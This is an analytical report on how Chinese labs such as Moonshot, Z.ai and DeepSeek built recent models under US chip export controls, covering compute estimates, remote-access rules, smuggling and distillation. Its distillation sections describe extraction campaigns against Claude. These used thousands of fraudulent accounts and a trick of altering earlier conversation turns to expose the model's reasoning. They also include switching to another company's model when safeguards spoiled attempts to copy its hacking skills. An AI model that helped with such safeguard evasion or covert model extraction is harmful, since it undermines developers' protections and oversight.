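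The comparison isn't perfectly even. Moonshot ran K3 in its own coding software on several tests and took many of the rivals' scores from other sources, although on DeepSWE, K3 scored almost the same with the standard software (67.3) as with Moonshot's (67.5). When Fable 5 refused a request, an older Claude model sometimes answered instead.

Outside rankings are broadly consistent with Moonshot's claims. K3 came fourth on the Artificial Analysis index and first in WebDev Arena, where people vote on web pages built by models (吕, 2026, *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*). It did much worse at hacking. K3 completed a simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven (*Sovereign by necessity*, 2026).

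### More customers than chips

On 19 July, three days after releasing K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers, though existing subscribers kept their access. According to Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, the company said that demand had nearly reached its capacity over the previous 48 hours and that it would reopen subscriptions in batches as it added chips. Many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models.

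The pause alone is weak evidence about export controls, because any company can run short of chips in the week of a popular launch. But K3's design made a shortage likely. It does more than three times as much arithmetic per token as K2, so Moonshot would have needed over three times as much computing to serve the same use. K3 is also hard to host because its parameters fill 1.4 terabytes, even when compressed to about half a byte each. Storing them takes the memory of 18 H100s, and Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more linked chips.

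Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July. Under the licence, businesses that sell access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. Through such agreements, a company with too few chips can earn something from customers it couldn't have served.

The complaints returned when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro early on 24 October, Beijing time. Some subscribers paying 199 yuan a month said they nearly used up their allowance after a few complex tasks, according to 01Founder's *KIMI之殇* (2026). One developer sent 49 requests through two accounts on the 699-yuan plan, one on the old terms and one on the new, and calculated that the old terms allowed 1.94 times as much use.

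At the same time, Moonshot cut its per-token prices for business customers by about a third. A company desperately short of chips would be unlikely to encourage more use. Moonshot may have been moving capacity from flat-fee subscribers to customers who pay by use, and 01Founder warns that outsiders can't judge the size of the shortage from quotas. 01Founder also recalls a dinner in 2024 at which one of Moonshot's founders turned down business customers because the company lacked compute. That is only an anecdote, but it suggests the shortage began well before K3.

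### The gap in the export rules

Export controls traditionally cover things that cross a border, such as chips, machines or software. A Chinese company that rents computers in Malaysia imports none of the hardware. It sends in data and instructions and gets back a trained model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export under its rules. Data centres abroad could therefore legally serve customers in countries where shipping the same chips required a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

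In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access to American AI. The bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to bring protections on remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipments, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's current term for AI.

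The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) puts the licensing duty on whoever supplies the chips. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to give a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, a group of more than 20 that includes China, Russia and Iran. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore counts as Chinese.

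The rule also applies after the chips have arrived, so if a data centre bought them for other customers and later starts serving a Chinese company on this scale, its owner or operator needs a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

A significant volume means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS introduced in October 2023, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 counts for about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The total covers a single data centre or several that operate as one over a network.

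At the speeds assumed above, 760 H100s would take almost four months to pre-train K2 and 12 to 28 months to pre-train K3. The limit lets a Chinese company rent enough chips for experiments, or for a model like those of 2025, but not enough to train a successor to K3 at a competitive speed. Serving users is easier to divide among separate sites than training is, so the rule should hurt training most, which matches what Tencent told its investors.

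A second part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk that chips will be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

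According to its text, the rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register on 19 November. The Associated Press had reported on 16 November that it took effect immediately, while Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrote that companies with pending or ongoing sales had 90 days to get licences. The 90 days, which end on 17 February 2027, apply only to data centres that were already providing significant computing power to the companies concerned. Those that carry on without a licence "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to an operator that wants Nvidia's next chips, but less serious for one that is content with the chips it has.

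Morrison Foerster also says BIS makes "contestable" assertions about whether some earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, but the firm doesn't dispute that the rule is a major change.

### Smuggled chips

Moonshot may also use Nvidia chips inside China, in addition to those it rents abroad. Chinese filings describe leased servers in China with Nvidia's B300, which is newer than the B200 and which American rules normally keep out of the country. Moonshot disputes the filings. If the filings are accurate, Moonshot's results depended partly on hardware the controls were meant to block, though its access to Nvidia chips may have been entirely legal if Moonshot is right.

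The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Singapore has confirmed that it looked into possible false declarations about servers exported via Singapore to Malaysia.

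Smuggled chips don't appear in trade statistics, so the known cases give at best a rough idea of the scale of smuggling. American prosecutors valued the servers in the Super Micro case at about $2.5 billion. Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia reportedly came to $12 billion, and some of those chips may have gone to China. At $40,000 for each chip and its share of a server, $2.5 billion would buy about 60,000 chips and $12 billion about 300,000. Megaspeed could have diverted at most about 300,000 chips, and the true number may be far lower or zero, since the company openly ran data centres outside China and no court has found that it diverted any. These figures exclude any smuggling that investigators haven't discovered.

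Amodei thought smugglers might hide $1 billion worth of chips, but probably not $100 billion. If the charges are true, the Super Micro case alone exceeds the lower figure, while both cases together are far below the higher one. Even so, either case involves far more chips than it takes to train a single model near the frontier. The 5,000 H100s that could have pre-trained K3 in a few months would be about 8 per cent of the Super Micro total.

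Some of the leakage was also a political choice. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. A coalition that can deny chips may therefore choose not to when its largest member wants a trade truce.

### What Moonshot expects if it loses access

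K3 is therefore poor evidence that chip denial fails, because Moonshot could still rent the chips, though the controls may have made them more expensive or harder to get in quantity. Moonshot's success is good evidence that a few thousand capable chips are enough to stay about five months behind, and that controlling shipments alone doesn't prevent a Chinese company from using that many. It shows little about how the same engineers would do with only Chinese chips.

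The November rule may soon provide a better test. The people who spoke to Reuters said Moonshot expected its release cycle to lengthen from six months to at least 12 if it were cut off from overseas providers, and that it might delay K4, its next major model, until mid-2027. On its usual schedule, K4 would be due around January.

If Moonshot's best model is five months behind at release and the next one takes six months, the company will be 11 months behind just before that next release. With a 12-month cycle, it would be 17 months behind. Smaller updates such as K3.1 Pro would reduce both lags, and other Chinese labs might release something better in the meantime, so China's overall lag would grow by less.

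The sources were unnamed, and people close to Moonshot have an interest in how the story is reported. A gloomy forecast could help the company argue for a licence or a larger share of the available Chinese chips, and could also prepare investors for a delay that has other causes.

Still, the forecast can be checked. If K4 comes out by March 2027 and is about as far behind the frontier as usual, either the rule isn't being enforced or Moonshot depended on foreign chips less than its own people thought. A release in the summer or later would support the forecast, provided that BIS hasn't granted Moonshot's providers a licence and American companies have kept to their schedules. But training for a January release would have been well under way before the rule appeared, so K4 may still have been trained for months on rented Nvidia chips, and the model after it would be a fairer test.

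## Z.ai's GLM models and the question of distillation

In January 2025 the United States put Z.ai, a Beijing company then called Zhipu AI, on its Entity List over research that American officials linked to China's military. Suppliers have since needed a licence to sell it Nvidia chips. In June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI said was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

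Z.ai kept growing after it was added to the Entity List. According to CAISI, its revenue has doubled every year since 2022 and reached $105 million in 2025. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, and by July its market value had risen from $7 billion to $65 billion. Z.ai could still rent chips over a network, because the Entity List restricts only shipments.

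American companies accuse Z.ai and its Chinese rivals of distillation, which here means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. A state whose labs do this benefits from the coalition's compute without getting any chips.

### From GLM-5 to GLM-5.4

Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026. The model has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and Z.ai trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026). The usual estimate of training compute, six FLOP per active parameter per token, gives 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice the total for DeepSeek V3. Five thousand H100s could do that much computation in about 40 days.

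GLM-5.1 followed on 7 April. It was a post-training refinement of GLM-5, so Z.ai did not repeat the expensive pre-training stage. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, accepts texts of up to a million tokens, five times as long as before. It has 753 billion parameters, again with 40 billion active, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. GLM-5.2 probably builds on the same pre-training run as GLM-5 because the two are so close in size, though Z.ai mentions an improved architecture on its project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. GLM-5.3 was out by October. On 23 November, subscribers to Z.ai's coding service got GLM-5.4, which can also interpret images (TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026)).

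If GLM-5.2 does share GLM-5's pre-training, most of Z.ai's progress between February and June came from post-training, which is also where distillation helps most.

### Running on Chinese chips and training on them

TechBriefly (2026) writes that Z.ai trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. If that were true, it would be strong evidence that a Chinese lab can manage without Nvidia. But Z.ai's own account of its work with Chinese chips is about running the finished model, which the GLM-5 Team adapted to chips from seven Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, Moore Threads and Cambricon.

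Running a model on an unfamiliar chip is much easier than training on it. A training run needs thousands of chips to work in step for weeks, and one faulty chip can interrupt all of them. A finished model may fit on a single server, and the developer can compress it first. To fit GLM-5 on one Huawei machine, the engineers stored its experts, which hold most of the parameters, at four bits each. Storing the whole model at four bits instead of 16 would shrink it from about 1,500 gigabytes to about 370. They also merged 13 small steps of the calculation into one to save time.

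Z.ai's tests of code written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, suggest that it used Nvidia chips for at least part of GLM-5's training. The model uses a method from DeepSeek called sparse attention, in which a small component picks the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens and the model ignores the rest. The team tried fast CUDA versions of this selection step, but they did not always pick the same tokens for the same text, and trial-and-error training broke down after a few steps. The team then switched to a slower version that always gives the same result. Engineers training only on Huawei chips would have had no reason to run these CUDA tests.

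In June, four months after GLM-5 came out, Shen (2026) wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips. Z.ai did train an image generator, GLM-Image, on Huawei hardware, and the press may have confused it with GLM-5.

### What distillation saves

A developer who distils a model sends it many questions or tasks, saves the answers and throws out the bad ones. The developer then trains a second model to predict the remaining answers token by token. Engineers call the first model the teacher and the second the student. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

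The teacher's reasoning is often more useful than its final answer, because the student can learn how to work through a problem. A developer who owns the teacher can go further and have it rate every token that the student writes. The GLM-5 Team did this with earlier versions of its own model, to restore skills that later training had weakened:

score = log (teacher's probability for the token / student's probability for the token)

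If the teacher gives a token a probability of 60 per cent and the student gives it 30 per cent, the score is 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 10 per cent and the student 40 per cent, the score is −1.39, and training makes it less likely. A lab copying a competitor's model usually gets only the text of its answers, so it can only train its own model to imitate them.

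Even so, imitation can save a lot of trial and error. GLM-5 made 32 attempts at each problem during training. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, about 97 of every 100 groups of 32 attempts contain no right answer and are wasted. A teacher model that solves the problem half the time needs only two attempts on average, and the student can start from its solution. The lab also pays fewer experts to write solutions and runs fewer failed experiments. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

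A stronger model can help train a weaker one even if the weaker model is never trained on its answers. For mathematics and science, the GLM-5 Team chose problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger "teacher models" could solve, giving OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro as examples. This removes problems that are too easy, impossible or supplied with a wrong solution. Z.ai published this itself, so American models clearly helped train GLM-5 in at least this limited way.

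Distillation can't replace pre-training. Anthropic has counted about 190 million suspicious exchanges between five Chinese companies and its Claude models. If each exchange had produced 2,000 tokens of usable text, the total for all five would be 380 billion tokens, or little more than 1 per cent of what Z.ai used for GLM-5. A student model also needs broad knowledge before it can learn much from a teacher model's reasoning. Z.ai got that knowledge from ordinary documents, and it filtered AI-written text out of the mathematics and science material.

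Generating the text used for distillation takes relatively little compute on American chips. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but a model with 200 billion active parameters would need about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP to generate 380 billion tokens, roughly 2 per cent of the compute for GLM-5's pre-training. The Chinese labs gain much more from the compute that the American company had already used to train the teacher model and run the experiments behind it. Osmonbekov (2026) points out that American export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation.

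### The accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs allegedly used resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. Anthropic did not name Z.ai.

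The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, were more than ten times as high:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
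| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Z.ai overstates how many separate answers Z.ai obtained from Claude for training. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Z.ai over ten days in June, but most of them tidied up material that Z.ai had already collected. Over the same ten days, Anthropic counted about 770,000 exchanges that passed through software for extracting and cleaning Claude's reasoning. Z.ai also used Claude to grade answers and to write tasks and tests. Claude was therefore also doing work that would otherwise have taken up Z.ai's own chips or staff.

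Anthropic's most surprising allegation is that Moonshot secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as Kimi's and saved some of them for training. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days and says DeepSeek did something similar. In effect, these companies were using American chips to serve some of their customers. But at 30,000 requests a day, Moonshot can't have saved much compute, so it was probably more interested in the training data.

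OpenAI accused Moonshot in the same month. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI linked part of a campaign against its reasoning models to people associated with Moonshot, but offered no hard evidence. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) also treats the link as an allegation. Anthropic has given more detail, saying it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies. But Anthropic is a competitor, and outsiders can't check its logs.

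Reuters found evidence independent of the American companies in a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements, and company and government documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. In January 2026, eight Chinese government agencies published a manufacturing policy that supports distillation, though it does not tell companies to copy American models.

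These documents show that distillation is common in China and that researchers discuss it openly. They are weaker evidence about the best Chinese models, because the projects Reuters describes were mostly small and used American models that were no longer at the frontier by 2026.

### How much it helped

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation was a standard technique, but they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft.

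Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its architecture. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who saw no evidence that the gains came from distillation, some of whom pointed to the model's technical innovations. They spoke in July, two months before Anthropic and OpenAI published their detailed accusations. Those accusations make it harder to believe that Moonshot did no distillation at all, but they don't refute its explanation of K3, because a lab can both redesign its model and copy a competitor's answers.

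The accusers have not supplied the crucial number, which is how much worse the Chinese models would be without American outputs. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation brought significant improvements with fewer exchanges than the labs had collected. That makes a large effect plausible, but the statement includes no figure for the improvement, and it is weak evidence about labs that already had strong models and good training methods of their own.

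GLM-5 shows what labs can learn from one another's published work. It uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, compressed attention memory and group scoring. Z.ai converted its model to sparse attention with only 20 billion tokens of training after a short warm-up, whereas DeepSeek had used 944 billion. Z.ai avoided a great deal of experimenting this way, without any help from American models.

The dates also make it hard to attribute GLM-5.2 to distillation from Claude. Anthropic's count of Z.ai's exchanges covers 17 days in June and July, and GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June. Z.ai could have used at most the earliest exchanges for GLM-5.2, and probably used the rest for GLM-5.3. It may have collected others that Anthropic didn't detect, but the ones Anthropic counted don't explain how Z.ai built GLM-5 or GLM-5.1.

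The evidence is better for GLM-5.3. Anthropic says that before the model's release, Z.ai tried to distil the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai then turned to another American company's best model, whose safeguards Z.ai's staff considered weaker, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. GLM-5.3 was still six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. Distillation evidently did not make GLM-5.3 as capable as the models it was distilled from, though it might have been further behind without it.

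### The delay of GLM-5.5

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, is late. People who spoke to Reuters blamed American companies' stronger safeguards against distillation, and said the American government's November rule on remote access would push the release back further, into 2027. If they are right, the length of the delay should indicate how much Z.ai depended on distillation and remote access.

Anthropic has strengthened its safeguards considerably this year. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training another model than the full reasoning. Since Fable 5.1, Anthropic has also stopped new programming accounts from altering the earlier part of a conversation, a common trick for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Anthropic can demand proof of identity from suspicious customers and ban those who don't provide it.

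The order of events helps a little to separate the two causes. The delay began before the mid-November rule, so the safeguards are a better candidate for explaining the first part. But models are often late for ordinary reasons, such as a failed training run, and Chinese labs were also short of H200s for part of 2026. Both the safeguards and the rule were in force during the slip into 2027, so the dates don't help separate their effects in that period.

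The effects of distillation and chip restrictions are also hard to separate because a lab can replace a teacher model's answers with more trial and error of its own, which takes more chips. Suppose post-training takes one month with American answers and two months without them, and the rule halves Z.ai's supply of chips. Losing either the answers or the chips alone would add a month, but losing both would stretch the work to four months, a delay of three. The third month comes from the combination, so no evidence could assign it to just one of the causes.

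Comparing Z.ai with other labs is a better way to separate the effects of the safeguards from those of the rule. The safeguards should slow every lab that relied on answers from American models, while the rule should mainly slow labs that rent chips abroad. So far the safeguards have not stopped the two companies with the highest counts in Anthropic's table from releasing models. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, and Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in November. Both may have used answers they had collected by July, so their 2027 models will be better evidence. If Alibaba, which now has its own chips, slows down as much as Z.ai does, the safeguards are the more likely cause.

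The attribution of the delay to the November rule also suggests that Z.ai had been renting chips abroad, or had planned to, since a company with enough hardware in China would have little reason to postpone a model over the rule. For almost two years, therefore, the Entity List had left open a way to use American chips that mattered to Z.ai, so GLM-5.2 is poor evidence that a lab can stay near the frontier without any access to them.

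If training on American models' answers did shorten China's lag, the chip restrictions have hurt Chinese labs more than the lag alone suggests, because the labs used those answers to make up for some of the missing compute. Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation, since large-scale distillation takes advanced chips. This is only partly right, because training a model of GLM-5's size on 380 billion tokens of collected answers would take little more than 1 per cent of the compute used to pre-train it. A lab needs most of its chips to pre-train the model it starts from.

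Labs that depend on distillation also have to wait for a model they can copy. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. American companies could therefore lengthen China's lag by holding back their best models, but they would give up the revenue from selling them. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

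## DeepSeek V4 and the partial move to Huawei chips

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, 16 months after V3, and did not say which chips it had trained the model on. Some press reports say DeepSeek used only Huawei's Ascend chips, while American officials say it used banned Nvidia chips.

### The failed run of 2025

After R1's success, Chinese authorities urged DeepSeek to train its next model, which the press called R2, on Ascend chips. The attempt failed, according to an August 2025 Financial Times report summarised by Tom's Hardware. The newspaper's unnamed sources blamed unstable chips, slow links between them and the limits of CANN, the software used to program them. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) reports that Huawei sent engineers to help on site, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for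 training and kept the Ascend chips for inference. By then it had missed its planned May launch, according to The Decoder.

One faulty chip can interrupt a whole training run, whereas a chip that fails during inference affects only the users on that server. If each chip fails once every 50,000 hours on average, a cluster of 2,000 chips has a failure about once a day. Each time, the engineers have to reload a saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since it was saved. If the chips fail ten times as often, training stops every two and a half hours and may hardly progress.

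The other two complaints fit what DeepSeek had published about V3. DeepSeek had needed special software to keep the H800's slow links from slowing training, and its engineers would have had to rewrite and retune much of that software for Ascend chips. Huawei's best chip at the time, the 910C, also lacked built-in support for the 8-bit numbers that had saved DeepSeek so much computation on V3.

DeepSeek did not give up on Chinese hardware. That same August it released V3.1, which uses a variant of the 8-bit format. DeepSeek said it had designed this variant for the next generation of Chinese chips.

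DeepSeek lost this time by following Beijing's advice. The American restrictions caused the delay only indirectly, because DeepSeek still had Nvidia chips and could return to them. Similarly, Chinese customs officers later kept H200s from Chinese labs.

### What changed between V3 and V4

V4 came in two sizes, Pro and Flash. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives their designs, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model, released in September.

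| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training compute, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as V3, but only a tenth of 10²⁶ FLOP. The 2,048 H800s that trained V3 could have pre-trained V4-Pro in a little over five months at the speed DeepSeek reached with V3. DeepSeek therefore didn't need newer chips for the final run, although it would also have needed hardware for experiments and post-training.

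Many of the changes in V4 reduce the computation and memory needed to process long texts. Some layers merge the stored entries for each small group of neighbouring tokens into one, then use only the most relevant merged entries. Other layers merge much larger groups and use all the merged entries. Both kinds of layer keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, because those usually matter most. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro does 27 per cent as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and needs 10 per cent as much memory for its record of the text.

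DeepSeek also found a better way to hide the traffic between experts. It divides the experts into small groups, which it calls waves. While a chip calculates for one wave, it receives the data for the next and sends off the results of the last. The report works out how fast the links have to be for this to succeed. If h is the length of the list of numbers that describes a token, and d is the width of an expert, then

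operations per byte sent = 6hd / 3h = 2d = 6,144

One gigabyte a second of link speed is thus enough for about 6.1 trillion operations a second. A chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second needs 65 gigabytes a second, and extra speed adds little. This low requirement makes chips with slow links more useful, whether the links are slow because of an American rule or because Huawei's engineers are behind Nvidia's.

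### Which chips trained V4

DeepSeek's report comes closest to answering this in its description of the waves, where DeepSeek writes that it "validated the fine-grained EP scheme on both NVIDIA GPUs and HUAWEI Ascend NPUs". EP stands for expert parallelism, or spreading the experts over many chips, and NPU is Huawei's term for an AI chip. The method made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a good conventional version, and up to 1.96 times as fast where delays matter most, such as when a model writes its attempts during trial-and-error training. So DeepSeek had an important piece of V4's software working on Huawei's chips, but it published only the Nvidia version at the time, and the quoted sentence is not about pre-training.

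Hours after the release, Huawei told reporters more directly that its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller model, according to a Reuters report cited in The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. The Jakarta Post (2026) left out the word "Flash" and attributed part of "the V4's training process" to Huawei. Tom's Hardware went further and wrote that V4 avoided Nvidia's supply chain "entirely", though the Huawei statement it then mentioned was about running the finished model.

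Huawei said that its chips did part of the training for Flash, the smaller model, but did not say the same of V4-Pro. It would have gained a lot from doing so, which suggests that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on other chips. "Part" of Flash's training could mean anything from most of the pre-training to a few days of post-training.

In February, before V4's release, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, which American rules keep out of China. The official thought the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia but would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had got them, according to Arab News. The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical traces of American chips from the model. The accusation is therefore hard to test, because finding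 no traces would be consistent with it.

V4's software also suggests that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips. DeepSeek built the training framework on the one it had used for V3, and its engineers checked new code against handwritten versions in Nvidia's CUDA to make sure the results matched bit for bit. They also wanted results to match exactly across pre-training, post-training and inference, which is much harder if the stages run on different companies' chips. None of this rules out Huawei's Ascend chips for some of the work, but engineers who had moved pre-training to Huawei would have had less reason to check their code against CUDA.

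For V3, DeepSeek published the type and number of chips, the hours they ran and an estimated cost. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the V4 report gives no information about the training chips. Quartz (2026) adds that the split between Huawei and Nvidia hardware is unknown. It is also unclear which stage of Flash's training used Huawei's chips, and whether any of the training took place outside China.

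DeepSeek most likely pre-trained V4-Pro on Nvidia chips and used Ascend chips for a limited part of the work on Flash. If the Nvidia chips were its old H800s, V4 is another case of a ban taking years to have an effect. If they were Blackwells, the export controls failed because nobody enforced them well enough. Either way, V4 doesn't show that a Chinese lab can train a strong model without Nvidia.

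In its report, DeepSeek rates V4-Pro's reasoning slightly below that of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and places it "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier. CAISI tested a wider range of subjects and estimated a gap of about eight months. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agent work, V4-Pro came close to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

### Post-training V4-Pro on the Ascend 910C

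On 5 June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a team including Huawei had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) lists Huawei's partners as the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and two other research institutions in the city, but not DeepSeek. The team further trained the finished model, whose weights anyone can download, so the project is no evidence about how DeepSeek made V4.

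It was full-parameter training, meaning the team could adjust all 1.6 trillion parameters. Many developers save memory by training only a small add-on to the model. Updating every parameter is a much harder test of the hardware, because the chips also have to store corrections and several running averages for each one.

In July the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute published the technical details in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026). With the standard open-source software, the chips did useful work at only 11.67 per cent of their theoretical top speed. Communication took 52 per cent of the time. The calculations were slow too, because each training step consisted of more than 200,000 separate operations, most of which took less than 20 microseconds. Many of these operations just copied numbers or converted them to another format. V4's attention method was a particular problem because it took about a quarter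 of the calculating time, during which the chip's arithmetic units were mostly waiting for data.

The engineers merged chains of small operations into single programs and built an AI agent, AuraKernel, to rewrite some of the slowest code. They reduced the number of chips that share each attention layer from four to two, which cut communication. They also moved some of the training data that the chips didn't constantly need into the servers' ordinary memory. These changes raised the useful speed to 34.22 per cent of the maximum, 2.93 times the starting point. DeepSeek had reached 39 per cent with V3 on the H800. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but software that used a third of the chip's maximum speed would no longer be a reason to give up on the chip.

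Memory was a bigger problem here than slow links, which had been one of the complaints of 2025. The team used a Huawei system that joins 384 chips with fast connections, and the traffic between experts took only 14.5 per cent of the communication time. But each processor had 64 gigabytes of memory, and training already used up to 54.6 gigabytes. DualPipe, the scheduling method DeepSeek had invented so that V3's chips could compute while exchanging data, needs a second copy of each chip's share of the parameters, so the engineers rejected it.

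In a modest training run, the team taught V4-Pro operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling deliveries or choosing sites for warehouses. The model's average score on four tests of the subject rose from 70.2 to 77.3 per cent.

The institute also tested stability, using V4-Flash on 128 chips. The run finished all 800 steps without a numerical failure. Each step covered 128 texts of up to 8,192 tokens, so the run processed at most 0.84 billion tokens. DeepSeek had pre-trained Flash on about 38,000 times as many tokens. A fault that occurs once every few weeks could ruin a pre-training run without appearing in a test this short.

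Post-training is also easier because the engineers start from a model that already works, so they can tell quickly if something has gone wrong, and a failed attempt sets them back days. In pre-training, small arithmetic errors can build up for weeks before anyone notices that the model is learning less than it should. The Shenzhen team also left out trial-and-error training, which it plans to do later. DeepSeek used that method to train separate versions of V4 for mathematics, programming and other fields before combining them into one model. Trial-and-error training is a more demanding test of the chips, because they have to keep updating the copy of the model that writes the attempts to match the copy being trained.

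### Serving users on Ascend chips

DeepSeek has moved much further toward Huawei with inference. AI companies normally give chipmakers early access to a new model so that the chipmakers can adapt their software before its release, and DeepSeek used to work closely with Nvidia's engineers. For V4, it gave early access to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers but not to Nvidia or AMD, according to a Reuters report cited in Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Ditches Nvidia, AMD for V4 Launch*. At first there weren't enough Huawei chips. According to index.vn, DeepSeek said V4-Pro's price could fall considerably once Huawei delivered its newer Ascend 950 in large numbers.

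Over the autumn DeepSeek published the software it had written for the move to Huawei chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that it released versions of several of its basic code libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips on 30 September. On 20 October it released DeepInfer, the system behind its large-scale services, for both Nvidia and Huawei chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips*, 2026). On 1 December it released the code that runs V4.1-Flash for the public on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Other companies can now use this software on their own Huawei chips without repeating DeepSeek's work.

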